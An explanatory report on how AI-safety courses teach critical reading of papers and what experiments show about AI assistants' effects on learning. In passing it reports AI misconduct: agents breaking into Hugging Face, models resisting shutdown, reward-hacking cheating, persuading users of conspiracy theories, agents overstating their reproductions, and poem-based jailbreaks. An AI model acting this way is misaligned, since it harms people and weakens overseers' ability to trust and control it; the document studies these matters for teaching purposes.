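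### From summary to evidence

Discussion questions can become more demanding within half an hour, as plans from an earlier BlueDot course show. One session in BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (March 2024) covers AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other and a human judges. One participant summarises the proposal, then everyone spends four minutes thinking of ways to improve it. Pairs pick the best ideas, discuss how they would test them and why they might fail, and report back to the group.

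Those questions are about a proposal. A facilitator could use a similar order for a paper with results, such as the one introducing ELEPHANT, a test of whether language models side with whoever is talking to them:

1. **What did the researchers do?** They gave models real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They also gave the models versions of the same disputes rewritten from the other person's point of view.
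2. **Which result supports the claim?** Models often sided with the narrator in both versions.
3. **What else could produce that result?** The researchers automated the rewriting, which might have dropped the details that made the new narrator look bad. A fair-minded model could then side with both narrators.
4. **How could we check?** Someone could read the pairs side by side and set aside those that lost important details.
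5. **What do you expect the check to show?** Everyone writes down a guess before the facilitator gives the answer.

The facilitator can answer because Alexis Wang did this check in a BlueDot project, which BlueDot Impact published in March 2026. She found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. When she used only the faithful rewrites, the measured rate of siding with both narrators fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. A group would therefore have been wrong either to accept the original figure, which overstated the problem, or to reject the whole test after the third question.

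A newer exercise, BlueDot Impact's *The Hugging Face Incident and the System Card*, has participants compare two accounts of related events. One is an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of how OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The other is OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the company's report on its own safety testing. Participants look for vague language and for topics the card leaves out, then use a template to evaluate at least one of its claims. They also read the limitations section of METR's investigation, which should discourage them from treating METR's account as definitive. Since the questions about vague language and omissions encourage suspicion, a facilitator could also ask which of OpenAI's claims are well supported.

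### Completion and project data

The most complete public figures on these courses are more than two years old. They come from *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024), which compares two rounds of a course that BlueDot no longer offers. Participants spent several weeks in discussions and then about four weeks on a project of their own.

| | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
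| Participants who attended session 8 | 71% | 67% |
| Participants who submitted a project | 36% | 50% |
| Submitted projects that judges considered high-quality | 42% | 56% |
| Participants who submitted a high-quality project | 15% | 28% |

The rise in submissions is encouraging. For the second round, BlueDot kept people in the same group for the project phase, gave them templates and had them set weekly goals, and any of these changes could have helped. The rise in quality is harder to interpret because the judges changed too, and the new ones may have been more generous. In June, BlueDot for the first time advertised for judges and gave applicants a short work test. It had previously relied on its own staff, facilitators and other contacts.

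BlueDot's current course pages give no completion rates, and its old rates wouldn't apply to a six-week course that ends with a one-page plan instead of a project. According to its 2026 blog posts, BlueDot rejects more than half of the applicants to its strategy course and about 75% of those to its governance course, so even a high completion rate would partly reflect whom it admitted.

### Project sprints

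Participants who want to do research can go on to a separate sprint. They spend 25 hours on a project and meet with about eight peers and an expert for an hour each week, according to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*. Many of them reproduce or extend a published result. They have much less time than students in the university courses and, unlike those students, choose their own papers.

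One participant in the January 2026 sprint, Mutalib Begmuratov, first planned to repeat a study in which harmful requests written as poems got around models' safety training. He dropped that plan because the paper left out too much detail. On his mentor's advice, he turned to a study by the research organisation FAR.AI that tested whether models will try to persuade users of harmful ideas. The four models he tested tried to argue for conspiracy theories 85–100% of the time.

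This confirms only part of the original findings, though Begmuratov concludes that it confirms them. He tested only models with public weights, and only on conspiracy theories, while FAR.AI's study also covered leading commercial models and topics such as crime and violence. Working out which part of a claim a reproduction supports would be a good task for a weekly meeting.

In the same sprint, Ivan Wiryadi tested probes that other researchers had trained to recognise high-stakes conversations. When he translated the test conversations into Indonesian, the probes' score on one model fell only from 0.905 to 0.896, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. He showed good judgment in pointing out that the score dropped more, by 6–13%, when the probes were tested on realistic conversations instead of the artificial ones used in training. That larger drop had nothing to do with language, which was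 the problem he had set out to study.

BlueDot chose these projects for its blog because they were among the best, so they show what a participant can achieve in a sprint but aren't typical. They also don't show that the sprint taught Wiryadi and Wang to read carefully, since both may have done so already.

Sam Dower of BlueDot advises participants to have AI write all their code, so that they can spend their few hours choosing experiments and interpreting results. This is sensible for such a short project. To check that the code runs the intended experiment, he suggests asking the model that wrote it for a summary, then questioning the model until they are satisfied. This check is weak, because the agents Salunkhe and colleagues studied reported far more successful reproductions than an audit could confirm. Participants could also run the code on a case where they already know the right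 answer.

### Critical reading or knowledge of a field

BlueDot judged in 2024 that its course taught knowledge much better than critical thinking. Jones reports that participants picked up knowledge very well, and that most of those interviewed could recall the gist of the main safety techniques. He rates the course as only okay at building skills. The discussions helped somewhat with critical thinking but didn't train it directly, and he suggests that deliberate practice could help a lot. He based these judgments on interviews, facilitators' comments and participants' work rather than on a test. But the modest verdict on critical thinking is more believable because people who run a course have little reason to understate its benefits.

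BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, part of the current technical course, allows 40 minutes for four readings on evaluations, or ten minutes each. That is about as long as Keshav allots to a first pass, which is enough to learn what a paper claims but not to check it. According to the outline in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, participants then choose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta and spend an hour on how that company tests its models.

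Many of the discussion questions also test comprehension. In the March 2024 session on interpretability, pairs had to recall three claims about neural networks from a well-known paper and explain terms such as "feature" and "circuit". The paper calls the claims speculative, but the pairs didn't have to judge how good the evidence was. Participants do need to understand the claims first, and facilitators were told to expect confusion.

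BlueDot Impact's favourite activity has a similar limit. *Teach-swap-explain* describes how each participant studies a different paper or case and teaches it to a partner in seven minutes. They swap roles, and some then explain to the whole group what their partner taught them. Participants rate the activity highly, and having to teach gives them a strong reason to prepare. BlueDot explains its appeal with principles from research on memory and motivation, but reports no measured effect on learning. Even if the activity helps people remember more, the listener hasn't read the paper, so they can't tell whether the teacher has overlooked a flaw.

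One activity from the March 2024 plans came closer to judging evidence. Participants took a known failure of language models, such as echoing the user's opinions, and guessed how training had caused it. Their partner looked for another explanation. They then had seven minutes to make a real model show the failure. Succeeding proves that the failure exists, but not which explanation is right, so the exercise could also have had participants propose a result that would distinguish the two.

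Good facilitation may not be enough to close the gap. In the Australian trial of medical journal clubs, groups with a facilitator and a checklist improved no more on an appraisal test than ordinary clubs did. The test was crude, and a BlueDot group spends longer preparing than most clinicians can, but the result is a reason not to assume that two hours of lively discussion makes people better at judging papers.

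### Whether a reading list teaches agreement

Someone who reads only what a course assigns may learn what people in the field believe without learning to question it. BlueDot aims to recruit people to work on AI safety as well as to teach them. In the 2024 retrospective, Jones describes participants not grasping how serious catastrophic risks are as a common failure. By that standard, a participant who understood the arguments but rejected them could look like a failure.

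In the 2021 seminar's final survey, 42% of respondents said they had become more concerned about AI risk, 5% said they had become less concerned, and 49% reported no change. Either good arguments or a one-sided reading list could produce this pattern. Only about half of the participants answered, and people who found the arguments weak may have left early. Those who became less concerned mentioned learning how much researchers disagree.

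Lens Academy's course is the most exposed to this problem because its main text argues for a single conclusion. In a reply to the participant's account, Lens Academy's founder says that the book is imperfect but makes a relatively compelling case for the risk of an AI takeover, and that the course will probably add other resources. Readers can list the claims they doubt, but a book written to persuade is unlikely to contain the best evidence against its conclusion.

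Organisers have several ways to bring out disagreement. In the second session of BlueDot's March 2024 course, participants voted on statements such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs". Pairs then had ten minutes to find where their votes differed and which underlying beliefs explained the difference. Because people voted before talking, nobody could adopt the majority's view. But participants were told to go with their gut and not to worry about evidence, so the exercise was better at revealing opinions than at testing them. A participant in the 2021 seminar had suggested going further by having people build the case for and against a view from first principles.

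*Can you teach context?*, written by Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman for BlueDot Impact, describes the organisation's *Context Week*, a four-day residential experiment in Berkeley that ended on September 3, 2026. The 24 participants read primary sources and debated positions that the organisers assigned to them. Arguing an assigned position makes people look for the strongest evidence on a side they may not hold, which a vote doesn't require. It can also reward clever advocacy, so it would help to have everyone say afterwards which argument they found strongest.

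The reading list can also include disagreement. BlueDot's current unit on evaluations includes a piece on whether models that resisted shutdown were trying to preserve themselves or had merely received ambiguous instructions. Reading a striking result alongside a rival explanation is good practice in judging evidence and requires no extra skill from the facilitator.

Disagreement is harder to bring out when everyone in the group shares an assumption. After the governance session in June 2024, some participants and a facilitator complained that the discussion had centred on the United States or had led people to assume Russia was a bad actor. BlueDot's selection process could make shared assumptions more likely, because BlueDot looks for applicants already taking action on AI safety, and few of them will think the whole concern is mistaken.

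A course could test whether it teaches participants to agree with worrying conclusions about AI by writing two versions of a short paper with the same method but opposite results. In one, a model tries to avoid being shut down, and in the other it complies. Each participant would read one randomly assigned version and list its flaws. If those who read the reassuring version found more flaws, they would be judging the conclusion rather than the method. The course could run the same test on new participants before their first session to see whether they already had that bias or developed it during the course.

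## Experiments on AI assistants and learning to read critically

Someone preparing alone for a weekly discussion can now ask an AI assistant to explain a difficult passage, summarise the paper or write the critique. A reader who asks for an explanation still has to judge the paper. One who reads only a summary relies on the model to select what matters, and one who asks for a critique may not judge the paper at all.

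To find out what people learn from an assistant, researchers have to test them without it. Few have done this with research papers. Most experiments involved essays, school lessons or programming, and most used models that are now well out of date.

### Explaining a passage

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. In randomly chosen sessions, students could use ChatGPT, and they most often asked it to explain concepts. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group, an effect size of 0.28. A week later they were still ahead by 3.9 points (0.21), although that difference could be due to chance.

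The first result is less reliable because more students in the ChatGPT group broke the rules during that test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains about a fifth of the gain, but the effect falls to 0.15 if they leave out everyone who admitted breaking the rules. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later. The questions covered facts and concepts, so the experiment suggests that students can learn a topic well with an assistant, but it doesn't show that they can judge a source.

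An experiment with programmers had a worse outcome. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) asked 52 people to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could explain the library or write the code. This half scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz afterwards, taken without AI. The effect size was 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.3. The group with the assistant wasn't significantly faster at the tasks either.

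The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which are closest to critical reading because both involve working out what is wrong. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. The researchers also watched recordings of the participants who had AI and sorted 24 of these participants by how they had used it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
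|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, and the other 12 about 33%. The control group must have averaged roughly two-thirds, so people who kept asking for explanations seem to have learned about as much as they would have without AI. This is only suggestive, because the groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more eager to learn.

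### Summarising a paper

Nobody appears to have given newcomers AI summaries of papers and then tested their judgement of the papers themselves. The nearest experiment, *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, 2025), tested comprehension. English pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two history passages of under 400 words. For one passage, each pupil used a chatbot that could define words, explain ideas and summarise the text. For the other, some pupils only took notes, and the rest took notes and used the chatbot.

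Three days later, the researchers tested the pupils and analysed results from 344 of them. Pupils in the notes-only group remembered 10.8 facts out of 20 from the passage they had studied with notes, compared with 8.8 from the passage they had studied with the chatbot (effect size 0.44). On questions that required them to connect ideas, they scored 4.9 out of 12 with notes and 4.0 with the chatbot (effect size 0.38). Pupils who combined notes with the chatbot did only slightly better than with the chatbot alone (effect sizes 0.13 and 0.14).

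People who take notes have to decide what matters and put it in their own words, which a reader of summaries can skip. But no group only read the passage, so using the chatbot may still be better than reading alone. The chatbot also ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model. The researchers point out in Schools Week's *Note taking is still king but can AI help kids understand context* that they tested only what was in the passage, so they didn't measure what pupils learned about its background. Background matters more for a research paper, where a reader may need to know that a stronger baseline exists.

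The pupils rated the chatbot as more helpful than taking notes, although they learned less from it. Of those who tried both separately, 42% preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred notes. A program that chose its methods by surveying participants could easily pick the one that teaches less.

A summary is useful for deciding whether to read a paper but risky for judging one, because it will often repeat the authors' framing. A short summary of the paper by Burns and colleagues would probably include the four-point gain in accuracy but leave out the loss function, where a reader could find the main weakness.

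### Writing the critique

In *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the trial that comes closest to teaching critical reading with AI. They recruited 46 students who had no training in critical reading or rated themselves average or below at it. Over two weeks, each student read six short papers on AI and chatbots, answered at least 18 questions about them in total, and then revised the answers.

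All the students first wrote their own answers. One randomly chosen group then saw an AI agent's assessment of their answers and the agent's own answer, written from the viewpoint of a researcher in another field. A second group got responses from several agents representing different fields. The control group saw only a standard reminder to improve their answers.

Before and after the training, everyone spent up to 90 minutes answering set questions about a new paper without AI. Four PhD students scored the answers without knowing which test they came from. Scores rose by 1.18 standard deviations in the group with one agent and 1.28 in the group with several. The control group's overall score did not rise significantly.

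These are large gains on an unaided test with real papers, which makes this the most encouraging result on AI and critical reading so far. However, each group had only 15 or 16 people, and the test came within three days of the training. The control group received no individual feedback, so a teacher who commented on every answer might have produced gains just as large. Few programs could afford such a teacher, which is a good argument for using AI.

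A bigger concern is that the test may not have measured how well students judge evidence. One of the system's questions was what a paper's introduction suggested about future research and applications. A student could answer that thoughtfully without checking whether the paper's evidence was sound. The students had also spent two weeks reading model answers to similar questions, and may have learned what a good answer looks like. Repeating the trial with a mix of sound papers and papers with planted errors would show whether students had become better at telling them apart.

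No comparable trial has tested what happens when learners hand the whole critique over to an AI assistant. Contractor and Reyes provide a rough substitute, because some of their students had ChatGPT write their essays. The table shows how graders rated the essays of three kinds of user, in standard deviations relative to the control group.

| What students used ChatGPT for | Essay written with ChatGPT available | Essay a week later without it |
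|---|---|---|
| Explanations | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Explanations and writing | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Writing | +1.50 | −0.14 |

The students who delegated the writing handed in by far the best essays but showed no benefit a week later. There were probably fewer than ten of them, and they may have been less interested in the topic from the start. Still, a teacher who graded only the first essay would have ranked the three groups in the wrong order.

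An assistant can also comment on a critique that a person has already written. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested this at ICLR 2025 by randomly selecting half of the conference's roughly 45,000 reviews for AI feedback, visible only to the reviewer and the organisers. Among reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time.

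The revision rates are solid evidence that the feedback changed what reviewers did. The 89% figure is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose those 100 reviews from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to favour longer reviews.

Most of the feedback was about clarity. When one reviewer asked how a method performed on the model Llama, the system pointed out that the paper already had results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. Corrections like that were rare, since the system had to be certain that the reviewer was mistaken and quote the passage that proved it. It was not supposed to suggest new criticisms. Nobody tested whether these reviewers later wrote better reviews without the feedback.

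### When help lowers later scores

People often do better work while they have an AI assistant but worse work after losing it. The best-known example is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which studied nearly a thousand high school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot got 48% higher grades on the practice problems than those without AI. When the researchers took the chatbot away, their grades were 17% lower than those of students who had never had it.

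Another group used a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers. Their practice grades were 127% higher, and they avoided most of the later harm. But KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* points out that they did no better on the final test than students who had practised alone.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) relates the drop to an older finding that learning lasts longer when people work actively on the material than when they take it in passively. A student who copies a solution doesn't practise working one out. Using AI may also reduce motivation. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), about half of 201 adults had access to GPT-5 for five reading comprehension problems, and then everyone answered three more without it. Across this and two arithmetic experiments, people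 who had used AI did worse alone and gave up more readily. The reading experiment took about 13 minutes, so its results may reflect people's reluctance to start working after an easy stretch more than any lasting loss of skill.

The drop isn't inevitable. Contractor and Reyes averaged the results of 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). In their own experiment, students with an unrestricted chatbot also learned more, probably partly because most of them used the full 35 minutes and spent the time they saved on writing on reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, many people would instead use an assistant to finish early.

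Designs that avoid the drop usually make people think before they see an answer. Fang and colleagues' students had to commit to an answer first. Another approach is to wait for a mistake before helping. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutoring with more than 6,000 middle-school students practising mathematics. The tutor helped most after a wrong answer, when it made students more likely to get the next attempt right. Students with the tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. On a later test, students did best if they had AI help and also had to get three questions right in a row, but Oreopoulos and colleagues describe even those gains as only marginally significant.

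Critical reading is harder to fit into such a system than mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is wrong. A tutor for paper reading would need papers with known flaws, or a model good enough to tell a fair objection from a bad one.

It is unclear how far results from older models apply to current ones. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that the model version made no significant difference to learning, perhaps because older models could already do most of the tasks. But models have become much better at judging papers, so people are more tempted to let them do it.

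### How well current models critique papers

Models are now very good at finding errors that have a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and it got 49 right. Several of its answers had first been marked wrong because they differed from the experts' solutions, but the errors were in those solutions. In economics, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that models' success rate at finding a single error in a paper had risen to 99%.

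Machine learning papers are a harder test because fewer of their problems have one right answer. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) inserted 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 AI conference papers, one per copy. They first mapped how each paper's claims depend on one another, so they could measure how far each contradiction was from the main claim. AI reviewers found contradictions more often when they were closer to the main claim. Prioritizing the main claim is right for a quick review, but a safety paper's crucial weakness may be in a detail of the setup.

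The contradictions may also be easier to find than genuine errors. People who checked 50 of them judged that 34% didn't fit with the surrounding sentences. And a paper can claim too much without contradicting itself.

Weighing a paper's findings is a separate skill, and the evidence on AI assistants is less favourable here. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and described the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch wasn't testing paper reviews, but a reviewer who can't identify a paper's central finding will also struggle to judge which flaws are fatal.

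Some older complaints about AI reviews may no longer hold. *PeerCheck* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 tended to give rejected papers higher scores than human reviewers did. The models' reviews emphasised theory, while people wrote more about methods and experiments, and "baseline" was among the 15 most common terms only in the human reviews. But these three models are far behind the current ones.

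### Whether people still need the skill

Some of this evidence suggests that learners shouldn't try to compete with AI critics. The experienced reviewers at *The BMJ* mentioned fewer than three of nine planted errors in a paper. The system at ICLR, which used a 2024 model, checked a review against the paper in about a minute for about 50 cents. A newcomer with two hours for a paper might learn more by having a model search for errors and spending the time deciding which questions to ask, which problems matter and what experiment would settle them. Teo and colleagues similarly want AI to take over some of the laborious checking while people remain the reviewers.

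The opposing argument is that someone has to be able to check an AI critic. In describing Shen and Tamkin's experiment, Anthropic argues that people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes settings. The experiment illustrates the worry, because people with AI fell furthest behind in debugging, the skill an overseer needs most. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had little to gain from publicising this result.

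Many safety papers are about models that might mislead their evaluators, so it would be odd to accept a model's verdict on such a paper without checking. Researchers also increasingly write papers with AI, and if models prefer their own output, they may review these papers too leniently. Teo and colleagues also confirmed that AI reviewers remain vulnerable to authors who manipulate a submission to get a better review.

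Both sides are partly right, because directing an AI critic well takes much of the same knowledge as reading a paper critically. Suppose a model lists ten objections to the paper by Burns and colleagues. One is that they tested only six models, and another is that a probe for any feature true of exactly one version in each pair would have zero loss. Both are correct, but only the second undermines the word "knowledge" in the title. A reader who can't follow the equation for the loss has no good way to see that.

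Checking an objection is usually easier than thinking of it, though. Anyone who knows what the loss function means can confirm the second objection in a few minutes, even if they would never have thought of it. So learners may not need to match a model at finding flaws, as long as they can tell whether a flaw is real and how much it matters. The case for teaching them to write critiques unaided then depends on whether writing critiques is the best way to learn to check them.

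Nobody appears to have tested whether assessing critiques written by a model teaches critical reading as well as writing one's own. A course could randomly assign half its learners to each method, then give everyone a new paper and a list of objections and ask them to sort the valid objections from the invalid ones without help. If the learners who had assessed model critiques did as well as the others, programs could spend much less time on unaided critique.

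### Assignments that keep the learner's judgement in play

The assignment with the best support so far has learners write a critique before they see the model's. The order isn't new, since ICSE's trainees also reviewed two papers before receiving any instructions. Fang and colleagues' students then revised their answers, but a teacher could ask for more. Learners could mark each of the model's objections as right, wrong or unimportant, and cite the passage that shows it. They should also say which of their own objections they now withdraw. Otherwise they may just add the model's list to their own, which would lengthen the critique without improving their judgement.

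A teacher can also give learners a partly wrong critique, such as eight objections to a paper of which three are false, and ask them to find the false ones. The exercise guards against trusting the model too much and reveals which learners agree with every criticism because criticism sounds clever. The number of false objections should vary, and sometimes be zero, so that learners don't expect a fixed number.

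Preparing such material used to be the main obstacle, but AI has made it much easier. Teo and colleagues' method for inserting contradictions could produce a sound and an altered version of the same paper for a class. A person should edit the altered passages, because learners would otherwise spot many of them by their clumsy transitions.

Learners who want help with comprehension can tell the assistant to explain terms and equations but not to evaluate the paper. This restriction is easy to get around, and Bastani and colleagues' hint-giving tutor suggests that such limits mostly prevent harm rather than improve learning. It does at least make learners notice when they ask for a verdict. After each explanation, the learner could write a sentence on what it implies for the paper's main claim.

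Asking people to explain a paper aloud tests whether they understand it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is experimenting with this in 2027 by requiring each submission to include a video in which one author explains the work. Its program committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI. The video is an imperfect test, because an author could read out a script written by a model.

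In a reading group, live questions would make that harder. The facilitator could ask a participant to explain the paper's key experiment for five minutes without notes, then ask what would have happened if one part had been different. For the paper by Turpin and colleagues on reward hacking, the facilitator could ask how the 6% figure would change if it included the cheating that the model admitted to. Someone who had read only a summary would probably not know that the figure left it out.

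Programs also need an occasional test without AI, because good assisted work can hide a lack of progress. Telling people not to use it won't be enough. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot despite explicit warnings. Fang and colleagues asked their students to record their screens. For a course that meets in person, it is easier to hand out a printed paper and collect handwritten critiques an hour later.
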